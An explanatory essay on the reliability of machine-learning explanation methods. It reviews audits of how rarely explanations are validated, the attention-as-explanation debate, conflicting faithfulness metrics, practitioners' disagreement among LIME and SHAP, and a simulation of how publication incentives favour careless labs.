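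Citations can also be a formality. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) mapped the citations among 185,384 papers, starting from everything published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing. Most citations to interpretability research came from papers outside the subfield, and a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation.

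Mosbach and colleagues then annotated 556 papers by hand to see how researchers used the work they cited. Many new methods grew out of interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from outside the subfield cited such findings without being driven by them. Researchers can presumably cite the sanity checks similarly, without running them.

This citation map has two further limits as evidence about flawed methods. A classifier assigned most papers to a subfield from their titles and abstracts, and it recognised interpretability work with 78% and 88% accuracy on two sets of papers with known labels. The interpretability category is also very broad, covering any paper whose main aim is to deepen understanding of language systems or methods. It can therefore include both a paper that introduces an explanation method and one that criticises it.

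Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the field. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for recent progress in language processing than the others did. The team suggests this is because specialists see the average paper, while outsiders mostly see the famous ones. The result fits poorly with the idea that specialists keep working on these methods because they overrate them, although someone can doubt a subfield's impact without knowing that a particular method fails a test.

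### What researchers test before they publish

In cancer imaging, 178 of the 371 studies (48%) reported no validation of their explanations. In 104 of the other 193, the validation came mainly from experts or users, who typically judged whether the explanation agreed with a doctor's reasoning, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Another 74 studies combined several kinds of validation, and 8 compared the explanations with clinical knowledge. Only 10 relied on quantitative metrics, and Fotopoulos and colleagues note that these metrics mostly measured the quality of the model's predictions, not of the explanations.

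The rate of validation varied widely by type of scan, from 77% for mammography and 72% for ultrasound to 45% for CT and 43% for MRI. Experts did most of the validation in mammography and ultrasound. One possible reason is that a radiologist can say in a few seconds whether a bright patch on a mammogram is in the right place, while judging a ranking of fifty texture measurements from a CT scan is much harder.

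Zhou and colleagues found similar habits in genomics, using a language model to extract the details from each paper. They found that 86% of papers used a single interpretability method, without comparing it with others or giving a reason for the choice. Nearly half of the papers checked their explanations by visual inspection. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included a laboratory experiment to test what the explanation suggested. Most papers reported one to three cases where the explanation matched known biology, typically without stating how many cases the researchers had examined or whether any had failed.

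A few successes are weak evidence when the number of attempts is unknown. If a method finds the right stretch of DNA in one sequence out of ten, a researcher who looks through thirty sequences will on average find three good examples, which is enough for a figure in a paper.

Zhou and colleagues showed that this concern is realistic. They adapted three models trained on DNA to predict where five proteins bind to it, then tried five interpretability methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. Other researchers had already located the binding sites by experiment, so the team could check whether the highest-scoring part of the sequence overlapped the true site.

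For CTCF, a protein that binds to a long and distinctive pattern, the methods did reasonably well. On one of the models, all five had a median overlap of more than half. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero for the vast majority of sequences with every method. The methods also disagreed with each other. The rank correlation between any two of them, averaged over all models and proteins, was below 0.4. A paper that tested one method on CTCF alone would make that method look successful, and an author who searched for a good example for SP1 could probably find one too.

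Low overlap with the binding site doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful, because the model may have learned a shortcut. SP1 tends to bind regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, so a model could do well by estimating how common those letters are. To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues masked the highest-scoring letters and checked whether the prediction changed. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction stayed high whichever method had chosen the letters. They conclude that none of the methods reliably found what drove the prediction. The model may also have relied on a signal spread across the whole sequence, in which case no short list of letters could explain the prediction well.

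Most of these researchers use interpretability methods rather than invent them. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined the inventors' work by auditing 617 interpretability papers from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They asked a language model twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper. In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. Authors claimed to test faithfulness in 56% of the papers and to run a user study in 11%.

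The share of new methods is only weak evidence that interpretability researchers in particular gain more from inventing methods than from testing old ones, because these conferences mostly publish new methods on every subject. The audit also shows that developers and users now focus on different methods. Only 18% of the conference papers were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, compared with 31% about concept-based explanations, a group that includes SAEs. Developers who have moved on to newer methods may have little reason to warn hospitals about the older ones.

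The 56% figure counts papers whose authors claimed to test faithfulness. The language model did not judge the tests, so a paper could qualify with only a weight randomisation test. Not all of the other 44% were negligent. Half of the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations. Someone who publishes a small decision tree can show the reader the whole model, so there is no separate explanation to test.

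There is also the question of how far to trust the language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 97%, and 25 checks across 20 questions amount to about one per question. The consequences differ a lot between the findings. Suppose the language model gives the wrong answer 12% of the time, equally often in both directions. If t is the true share of papers with some property, the audit would then report

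0.88t + 0.12(1 − t).

For faithfulness tests, the reported 56% implies a true share of about 58%, so the finding hardly changes. But a true share of zero would be reported as 12%, slightly more than the 11% reported for user studies, so in principle every one of those user studies could have been counted by mistake.

That is very unlikely in practice. Whether a paper describes an experiment with volunteers is easier to judge than most of the other questions, and the share of papers that did was stable across the six conferences, between 9% and 11%. Still, the calculation means that small percentages from this audit are rough. The genomics audit is more reliable here, because one of its authors checked 100 papers and agreed with 98% of what the language model had extracted.

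*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, an earlier review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023), covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, it found that 1 in 3 papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, usually a few explanations that look sensible. About 1 in 5 evaluated their method with users.

### Why estimates of user testing run from under 1% to 20%

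Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large research database. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The team read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested their explanations on humans. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that she had expected 30% or 40%.

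| Audit | Papers examined | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with a term for explainable AI in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on interpretability, from three machine learning conferences | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, extra check | Papers on interpretability from a vision and a language conference | 19% and 20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |
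| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | 28%, plus many of the 20% that mixed several kinds of validation |

These figures look contradictory, but most of the gap comes from how the researchers searched and what they divided by.

The count of 128 is certainly too low. The team read only papers with a word such as "human" or "user" directly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the filter would have excluded an abstract with the sentence "We ran a user study with 40 doctors", even though "user study" is the field's standard term for such a test. It would also have excluded a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues write as though the other 18,001 papers contained almost no human tests, but they didn't read them.

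Other searches have found many more. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) had found 220 by July 2022, while *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) selected 97 core papers from five years. The total evidently depends on the search terms and on how strictly the reviewers screen papers.

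Even so, correcting the count leaves the rate far below 20%. If all 607 papers belonged to the 18,254, the rate would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues point out that an error by a factor of ten would still leave the rate at 7%.

The rest of the difference comes from which papers were counted. The 18,254 papers include any with a phrase like "explainable AI" or "transparent machine learning" in the abstract. A paper from a hospital team that builds a model to predict infections and adds a SHAP chart at the end would count. So would a paper from chemists who use an explanation to find a promising molecule and then test the molecule itself, which makes a user study unnecessary. The conference audits cover only papers whose main subject is interpretability, where it is more natural to expect a user study.

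Venue explains some of the gap between 11% and 20%. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from the 2025 editions of CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL. They found user studies in 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers, close to what Nauta and colleagues had found. The samples are small, though, as the published percentages match totals of 26 and 56 papers, which would mean about 5 user studies at CVPR and 11 at ACL.

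The most useful figure would be how often researchers who claim that an explanation helps people go on to test that claim, and none of these rates measures it. Among the 237 relevant papers that Suh and colleagues read, the rate was 54%. That is probably too high, because their search selected papers with phrases like "user evaluation" in the abstract, and researchers mostly use such phrases when they have done one. The true figure is presumably between 54% and the low rates for the field as a whole.

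A user study can show whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without it. A low rate of user studies therefore weakens claims that interpretability methods are useful, including the defence that a flawed method is good enough for the job. It doesn't mean that the explanations are unfaithful, because researchers can test faithfulness without human participants.

Many of the existing studies could not settle that point. Pičulin and colleagues found that most lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. Without such a comparison, a researcher can't tell whether users benefited from the content of the explanation or just from having something to read. Suh and colleagues report that 13 of the 128 papers they examined didn't give the number of participants. In some evaluations, people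 did little more than say whether they found the output explainable, or they compared it with an alternative that contained obvious errors.

Peters and Carman examined how far researchers generalised from their samples in 220 papers. Of these, 88.2% included no reason for the sample size, and 150 (68.2%) contained at least one conclusion about people or users in general, such as "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." Of those 150, 127 included no justification for the sample size. A manager who wants to believe that explanations build trust can easily find a paper with that conclusion without learning that the participants were a few dozen students.

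### Whether authors who cite the critics behave differently

If ignorance were the main reason for poor testing, authors who had read the criticism should test more. Suh and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argued in *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017) that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves and ignoring what social scientists know about how people explain things. They examined 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI and found that none tested its explanations on people.

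Of the 253 papers that mentioned some kind of human testing, 11 cited Miller and colleagues. Six of those 11 (55%) included a test with people, compared with 54% of the whole group. Suh and colleagues take this as a sign that even authors who point to the need for such tests fail to run them.

The five papers show that awareness isn't always enough, assuming their authors had read what they cited. A sample of 11 papers is too small to show much else. With 6 of the 11 testing, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 23% to 83%. Reading Miller and colleagues could raise the rate of testing by half, have no effect, or even be associated with a much lower rate, and this result would be unsurprising in each case. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 74%, the team would have needed at least 50 papers that cited the criticism.

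The way the papers were selected also makes the comparison harder to interpret. All 11 came from the group whose abstracts mentioned human testing, where the rate was already high. If the criticism persuaded some authors to run a user study they would never otherwise have considered, more papers would enter that group, and a comparison within the group would miss this effect. There is also a bias in the other direction, because authors who already planned to test their explanations on people have more reason to cite a paper that recommends it.

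Miller and colleagues also asked for a kind of test and had not shown that any particular method was broken. Someone might ignore a general call for user studies because they are slow and expensive, yet stop using SHAP to predict the effect of a change after reading a proof that this can fail. To find out, researchers could collect papers published since 2022 that use SHAP on neural networks for that purpose, record which ones cite the impossibility theorem, and count how many in each group include a rerun of the model to confirm what the scores suggested. Reruns cost a lender or a hospital very little, so neither ignorance nor expense would explain why authors who cited the theorem skipped them.

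## Missing definitions and conflicting tests

Suppose the lender buys software from a vendor that draws a bar chart of reasons for every refusal, and a consultant shows that the bars don't predict what happens when an applicant's figures change. The vendor can reply that the chart is meant for something else, such as showing how the applicant differs from an average one or giving staff something to discuss with customers. If nobody wrote down what the chart must do, the consultant's test can't settle whether it works.

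The same thing could happen across the whole field. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Researchers and users have not agreed on what an explanation of a model must do.
2. A failed test counts against a method only if the test measures something that the method should do.
3. When a method fails a test, its defenders can therefore name a different purpose, and they can usually find a test that the method passes.
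4. People keep using a method while such a defence is available, and would stop if an agreed definition ruled it out.

If all four claims are true, the lack of a definition helps to keep flawed methods in use.

Claim 2 is hard to deny, since a tool that fails at one task can still be useful for another. But it is a defense only for people who haven't stated their purpose. If the lender tells applicants that raising their income will help, it has stated a use for its chart, and the chart can be tested for that use whatever other people mean by "explanation". The other three claims depend on evidence.

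### Definitions from 2016 to 2026

When Lipton surveyed the field in 2016, many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that everyone might agree on the meaning without having written it down, or the word might be ill-defined, in which case such claims could have a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that it was ill-defined, because researchers wanted different things from interpretability: reasons to trust a model, clues about causes in the world, confidence that the model would work in new conditions, useful information for a decision-maker, or evidence of fairness.

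The same explanation can serve some of these aims and work against others. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would be faithful to the model and would help a researcher find the problem in the data. But a doctor who read it as a medical fact might give a patient with asthma less care.

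"Transparent" was no clearer, since it could mean that a person can work through the model's whole calculation, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure provably reaches a single solution. Training a linear model with thousands of inputs reaches a single solution, but nobody could work through the model's calculation by hand. Lipton suggested that a compact neural network might be more transparent in the first sense.

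Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, approached the problem through testing. They argued that an evaluation should match the contribution a researcher claims, and they described three levels:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation uses real people and real tasks. Loan officers would handle applications with and without the explanations.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses people and a simplified task. Volunteers might read an explanation and try to predict the model's output.
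- **Functionally grounded** evaluation uses no people. A formal definition stands in for quality, such as how far the risk score falls when a researcher deletes the top-ranked fact.

The scheme helps to show when a test doesn't fit a claim. A researcher who says that explanations help loan officers, but reports only a deletion score, has tested at the wrong level. However, the scheme doesn't determine which formal definition to use in tests without people, which need the fewest resources. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that application-grounded evaluation was rare in language research, because it takes a lot of time and each test suits only one application.

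In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the main problem is a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims that some possible observation would prove wrong. Their example is a heat map that highlights a cat's ears, which leads the viewer to conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. To make that claim falsifiable, a researcher could predict that covering the ears will lower the network's "cat" score more than covering an equally large patch elsewhere. Without such a prediction, a map that highlighted the whiskers or the whole cat would have looked just as successful. They also warn that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is faithful.

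By 2026, researchers had at least narrowed the question of how to define "interpretable". Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as necessary for most explanations, and they want a separate definition for each purpose, such as debugging or auditing, instead of a single one. But they complain that the field developed its methods before it set objectives, and only 11% of the papers they audited contained a formal definition.

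*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to newer methods, in which researchers alter a model's internals and watch the output. These methods produce testable claims more often than heat maps do, but many of the claims still don't meet the standard. In one example, a model learns to translate into Spanish using texts in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and tests on similar texts would not show which. Only the "doctor" reading would mean that the model infers gender from a profession.

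The field still has no agreed definition of interpretability, although many researchers now accept faithfulness as a requirement. This shared requirement would considerably weaken the argument that flawed methods stay in use because definitions are missing, but researchers do not agree on how to recognise a faithful explanation.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention is a component of many language models. In the models at issue here, it gives each word of a text a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The model then bases its output on the weighted average

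h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T,

where h_t is the list of numbers that represents word t and α_t is that word's weight. Many researchers displayed the weights as a heat map over the text, on the assumption that heavily weighted words were responsible for the output. Chaszczewicz calls this early reading of the weights as importance "abstract and ill-defined".

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties they expected of a faithful explanation. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, which read text in order, so each word's representation also contains information about its neighbours. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

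They first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting a word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and the gradient, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. A τ of 0.4 means that, ignoring ties, the two measures put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

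Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. First they shuffled the weights at random, which often left the output nearly unchanged. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found very different ones. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the network gave the same score. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible. The exceptions included hospital notes that indicated diabetes, where a few telling words mattered and moving the weights changed the prediction.

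Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained part of the network computes those weights, and the rest of the network learned to work with it. By overwriting the weights separately for each text, Jain and Wallace had not shown that any actual model would produce the alternatives. (They had acknowledged themselves that the attention component might consider such weights unlikely.)

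Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. In one, they gave every word equal weight. This hardly reduced accuracy on two news datasets, which means attention isn't needed there, so they dropped those datasets from the debate. In another, they trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights varied a lot for notes about patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising for those notes.

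For the third test, they trained whole new networks to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets with little or no loss of accuracy, although the weights could not move as far from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this model. The table shows the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

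| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the four, so the two sets were not equally good accounts of which words matter.

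The two teams agreed on most of the facts. Attention correlates weakly with other measures in these networks, and a network can often reach the same output with different attention weights. They disagreed about what those facts implied because they meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know why the network made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one doesn't refute the first, and researchers would need to test both on people. If it has to be the one faithful account, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the results should make researchers hesitate.

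*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that the main studies in the debate over attention gave faithfulness as their goal, usually for a model's developers, and asked why they didn't use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. Some of those methods had failed the sanity checks two years earlier. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) judged attention by its effect on people's trust and reliance. Their experiments with people led them to conclude that it failed by that standard, even on tasks where it correlated well with other measures. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the debate to be resolved soon.

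The dispute is good evidence that a method that fails a test for one purpose can be defended for another. But it's a poor example of vagueness protecting a method from criticism, because Wiegreffe and Pinter specified which use they were defending and which they weren't. A researcher who cites only their paper's title and then presents attention weights as the reason for a prediction claims more than they did.

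### Tests of faithfulness that contradict each other

Agreeing on faithfulness would not have ended such disputes, because tests of faithfulness also conflict. Two common ones, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, show how. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output that needs explaining, and let R be the set of facts that an explanation selects. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R), and comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except R).

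A good selection of facts has a low sufficiency value, meaning that the facts nearly produce the score by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness value, meaning that the score falls without them.

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model starts from a refusal score of 0.2. It adds 0.6 if the applicant has a missed payment, a past default or both, and 0.1 if she has recent credit inquiries. An applicant with all three gets 0.9, but the explanation may name only one reason.

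| Reason given | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Recent inquiries | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the features differently here, though both are calculated correctly. The missed payment scores higher on sufficiency because it is almost enough on its own to produce the refusal, but the inquiries score higher on comprehensiveness because, when the missed payment is deleted, the past default makes up for it.

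Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third test called infidelity. To measure infidelity, the researcher changes the input in many ways, uses the attribution scores to predict each change in output, and averages the squared errors. They argue that "faithful" leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. The setting can justify some of these choices. For refusal notices, for example, it supports parts of the bank's proposed procedure but leaves others unresolved.

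Other conflicts come more from unreliable measurement than from differences in meaning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined tests that erase pixels and record how the output changes. They trained a network to classify small photographs and made maps with four saliency methods, plus an edge detector that ignores the network. They erased pixels from the most important down, from the least important up, or one at a time, and replaced each pixel with the average colour or a random one. Using an approach from research on psychological tests, they ranked the methods separately for each photograph and measured how well the rankings agreed.

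The rankings could be unreliable from one photograph to the next, and details such as the replacement colour could change the results significantly. Tomsett and colleagues also concluded that the metrics did not measure the same underlying property. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the method that comes first on one metric often comes last on another.

A rough calculation shows how much room this could leave. Three ways of erasing pixels and two replacement colours make six versions of the test. If the six rankings of the five methods were completely unrelated, any given method would come first on at least one version with probability

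1 − (4/5)⁶ ≈ 0.74.

That includes the edge detector. Real metrics are partly correlated, so the true probability would be lower. But someone who can choose the metric after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding a favourable one.

According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), rankings of attribution methods depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, such as noise or a computer-generated filling. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, reports that results also depend on the size of the erased patches and on whether the researcher tracks the model's predicted class or the correct one.

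Some metrics also give high scores to explanations that are plainly wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect saliency map that scored higher than leading methods on existing metrics. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) found a similar problem with the score that LIME reports for how well its simple model fits the complex one. They trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists had written part of a medieval Bible, so they could read the true rules from the tree. For one prediction, LIME ranked the right features first, with a fit score of 0.13. They then overwrote three randomly chosen features with an absurd value. LIME's new explanation got the direction of some of the evidence wrong, but its fit score rose to 0.39.

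Researchers can test the metrics themselves. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes work by Chan and colleagues, who measured how often each metric scores a real explanation above a random one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. The test is a sensible minimum standard, but these are the same two metrics that gave opposite results for the refused applicant. A stricter test would check each metric against the correct explanation, but *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that the correct explanation is usually unknown.

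The claim that defenders can usually find a test their method passes therefore looks sound, at least for attribution methods. These studies didn't measure how often authors take advantage of this.

### What data scientists do when explanations disagree

Users face the same problem when two methods give different explanations of one prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the explanations disagree.

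Nearly all of them (24) thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities. They compared the most important features instead, typically the top five to ten. Twenty-one counted a different set of top features as a disagreement, and 18 counted a different order. Nineteen counted a different sign, as when a bankruptcy supports a loan refusal in one explanation and counts against it in another.

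Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same position:

rank agreement = (number of features in the same position in both top-k lists) / k.

Suppose one method lists income, debt and age as the top three reasons for a refusal, and another lists income, age and job. Both lists include income and age, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only income has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Two further measures also require the signs to match, and the last two compare the order of any set of features the user cares about.

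The team then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a common way of estimating SHAP), the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used two data tables, one on criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one on German loan applicants, with four kinds of model for each. They also tested the methods on a network that sorts news sentences by topic and one that classifies photographs.

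On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several of the neural network's predictions, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low with the other. The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the methods in one of these two pairs disagreed strongly with those in the other. Disagreement was generally worse on the German data, which has 20 features instead of 7. The disagreement for neural networks was similar to or worse than that for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

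Feature agreement on COMPAS was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top 5 of only 7 features. Any two such lists share at least 3 features, so the measure can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average about 0.71.

For the news sentences, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of the image, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

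In a follow-up study, 25 people from universities and companies each looked at five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. They judged the explanations to mostly or completely disagree in 68% of cases. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose either method or say "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7%. In a third of cases, they justified their choice by the method's general merits, such as its theory or a more recent publication date. In 32%, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23%, they said that LIME or SHAP was better for tabular data.

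Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they dealt with disagreements in their own work. They report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no way to decide. That is 12 of the 14 people who said they had met the problem at work. Seven of the 12 had personal rules of thumb and five had no answer, while the remaining two participants used a metric such as fidelity. With so few people, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 98%. Some of the rules were also less arbitrary than this description implies, since a method's theoretical basis is a relevant reason to choose it.

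When two methods disagree, their results may both be correct answers to different questions, as those of LIME and SHAP were for the refused applicant. The data scientists had seen the conflict but had no shared way to decide which method measured what they needed.

This only partly supports the claim that an agreed definition would change what people use. Some of those without an answer might welcome one, and a participant hoped that the "research community can provide some guidance". It's less clear that a definition would change the choice of someone who uses SHAP because everyone uses it for tables, or who prefers whichever chart matches their intuition, since they don't rely on the missing definition to defend that choice.

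### Reasons to put less weight on definitions

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) agrees that "interpretability" has no precise meaning, but doubts that interpretability is needed to solve the problems it is supposed to solve. People usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. A lender could look for discrimination by comparing refusal rates for men and women with similar finances, without explaining individual decisions. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, points out that Krishnan does not say researchers should abandon the concept.

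On this view, anyone told "that was not its purpose" should ask what the purpose is and test whether the method achieves it, without having to define "explanation" first. This works well for detecting discrimination or debugging, but less well for refusal notices. The law requires the lender to give its principal reasons, so the explanation is itself the goal, and someone has to decide what makes it accurate.

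Moshkovitz and colleagues think it is unlikely that agreement on explanations will emerge from trying out methods. Deep learning did advance ahead of its theory, but its researchers could see whether their predictions improved, and explainability research has no comparably clear sign of progress.

Deep learning researchers didn't need to agree on what "learning" means as long as they accepted the same scores. Flawed interpretability methods may therefore stay in use more because the field lacks an accepted test than because it lacks a definition. The work on metrics also fits this explanation better, since many researchers already share a rough definition of faithfulness but their tests still give conflicting results.

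Some flaws count against a method on almost any definition. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats sensitivity to a model's learned parameters as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. A saliency map that ignores those parameters can't help anyone debug or audit the network, or compare it with another. Such a map can't be defended just because users find it convincing, since they might be equally convinced by the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

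Yona and Greenfeld defended guided backpropagation by disputing the test images rather than changing the method's purpose. A better definition would not have prevented this disagreement, because it was about evidence. A bank that uses SHAP scores from a neural network to tell applicants which figure to change cannot blame a missing definition either, because its purpose is clear. If the practice continues, it must have another cause.

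## Publication incentives: models and evidence

Researchers can usually publish a paper that includes a SHAP chart or proposes a small improvement to SHAP, but checking whether a chart is faithful may take longer and produce nothing publishable. If careers depend on publications, flawed methods could stay in use even when all researchers are honest. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) tested the logic of this argument with a simulation of competing labs. The simulation is not about AI, but the mechanism could operate in any field that hires people based on how many papers they have published.

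### How careless labs take over the simulation

In the simulation, 100 labs test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each lab has three traits. Power, W, is the probability that the lab gets a positive result when a hypothesis is true. Effort, e, is a number from 1 to 100 that measures how much the lab does to avoid false positives, such as collecting more data. The replication rate, r, is the share of the lab's studies that repeat published work.

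Effort slows a lab down. At each step, the probability that it starts a study is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

In return, effort lowers the false-positive rate, α, which is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

In the model, labs publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. They start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which together give a false-positive rate of 5%. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows what happens when a lab with the same power puts in less effort and tests only new hypotheses.

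| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Papers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 (64%) |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 (31%) |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 (12%) |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies, but readers can't tell those 8 papers from the 60 false ones.

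After each step, the simulation picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the lab with the most points, which come mainly from publications, becomes the parent of a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, with a 1% chance of a small random change in each trait that Smaldino and McElreath allow to vary. In real science, the parent might be a successful professor whose doctoral students learn her habits and later start their own labs, or a famous group that unconnected researchers imitate.

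Random changes make some new labs slightly more careful than their parents and others slightly less. The less careful labs publish more, so they become parents more often. Average effort therefore falls over the million steps of the simulation, even though no lab ever decides to take less care. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power vary, the labs ended up declaring every hypothesis true. Smaldino and McElreath call that version unrealistic, since no real lab could get away with it.

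They also tested whether replication would stop the decline in effort. Every replication was publishable and earned half a point, versus one point for a new finding, and a lab lost 100 points if its finding failed to replicate. Effort still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications, because, as Smaldino told Science News, "not everyone gets caught." The penalties hit many careless labs, but the few that escaped had the highest scores and founded the next generation.

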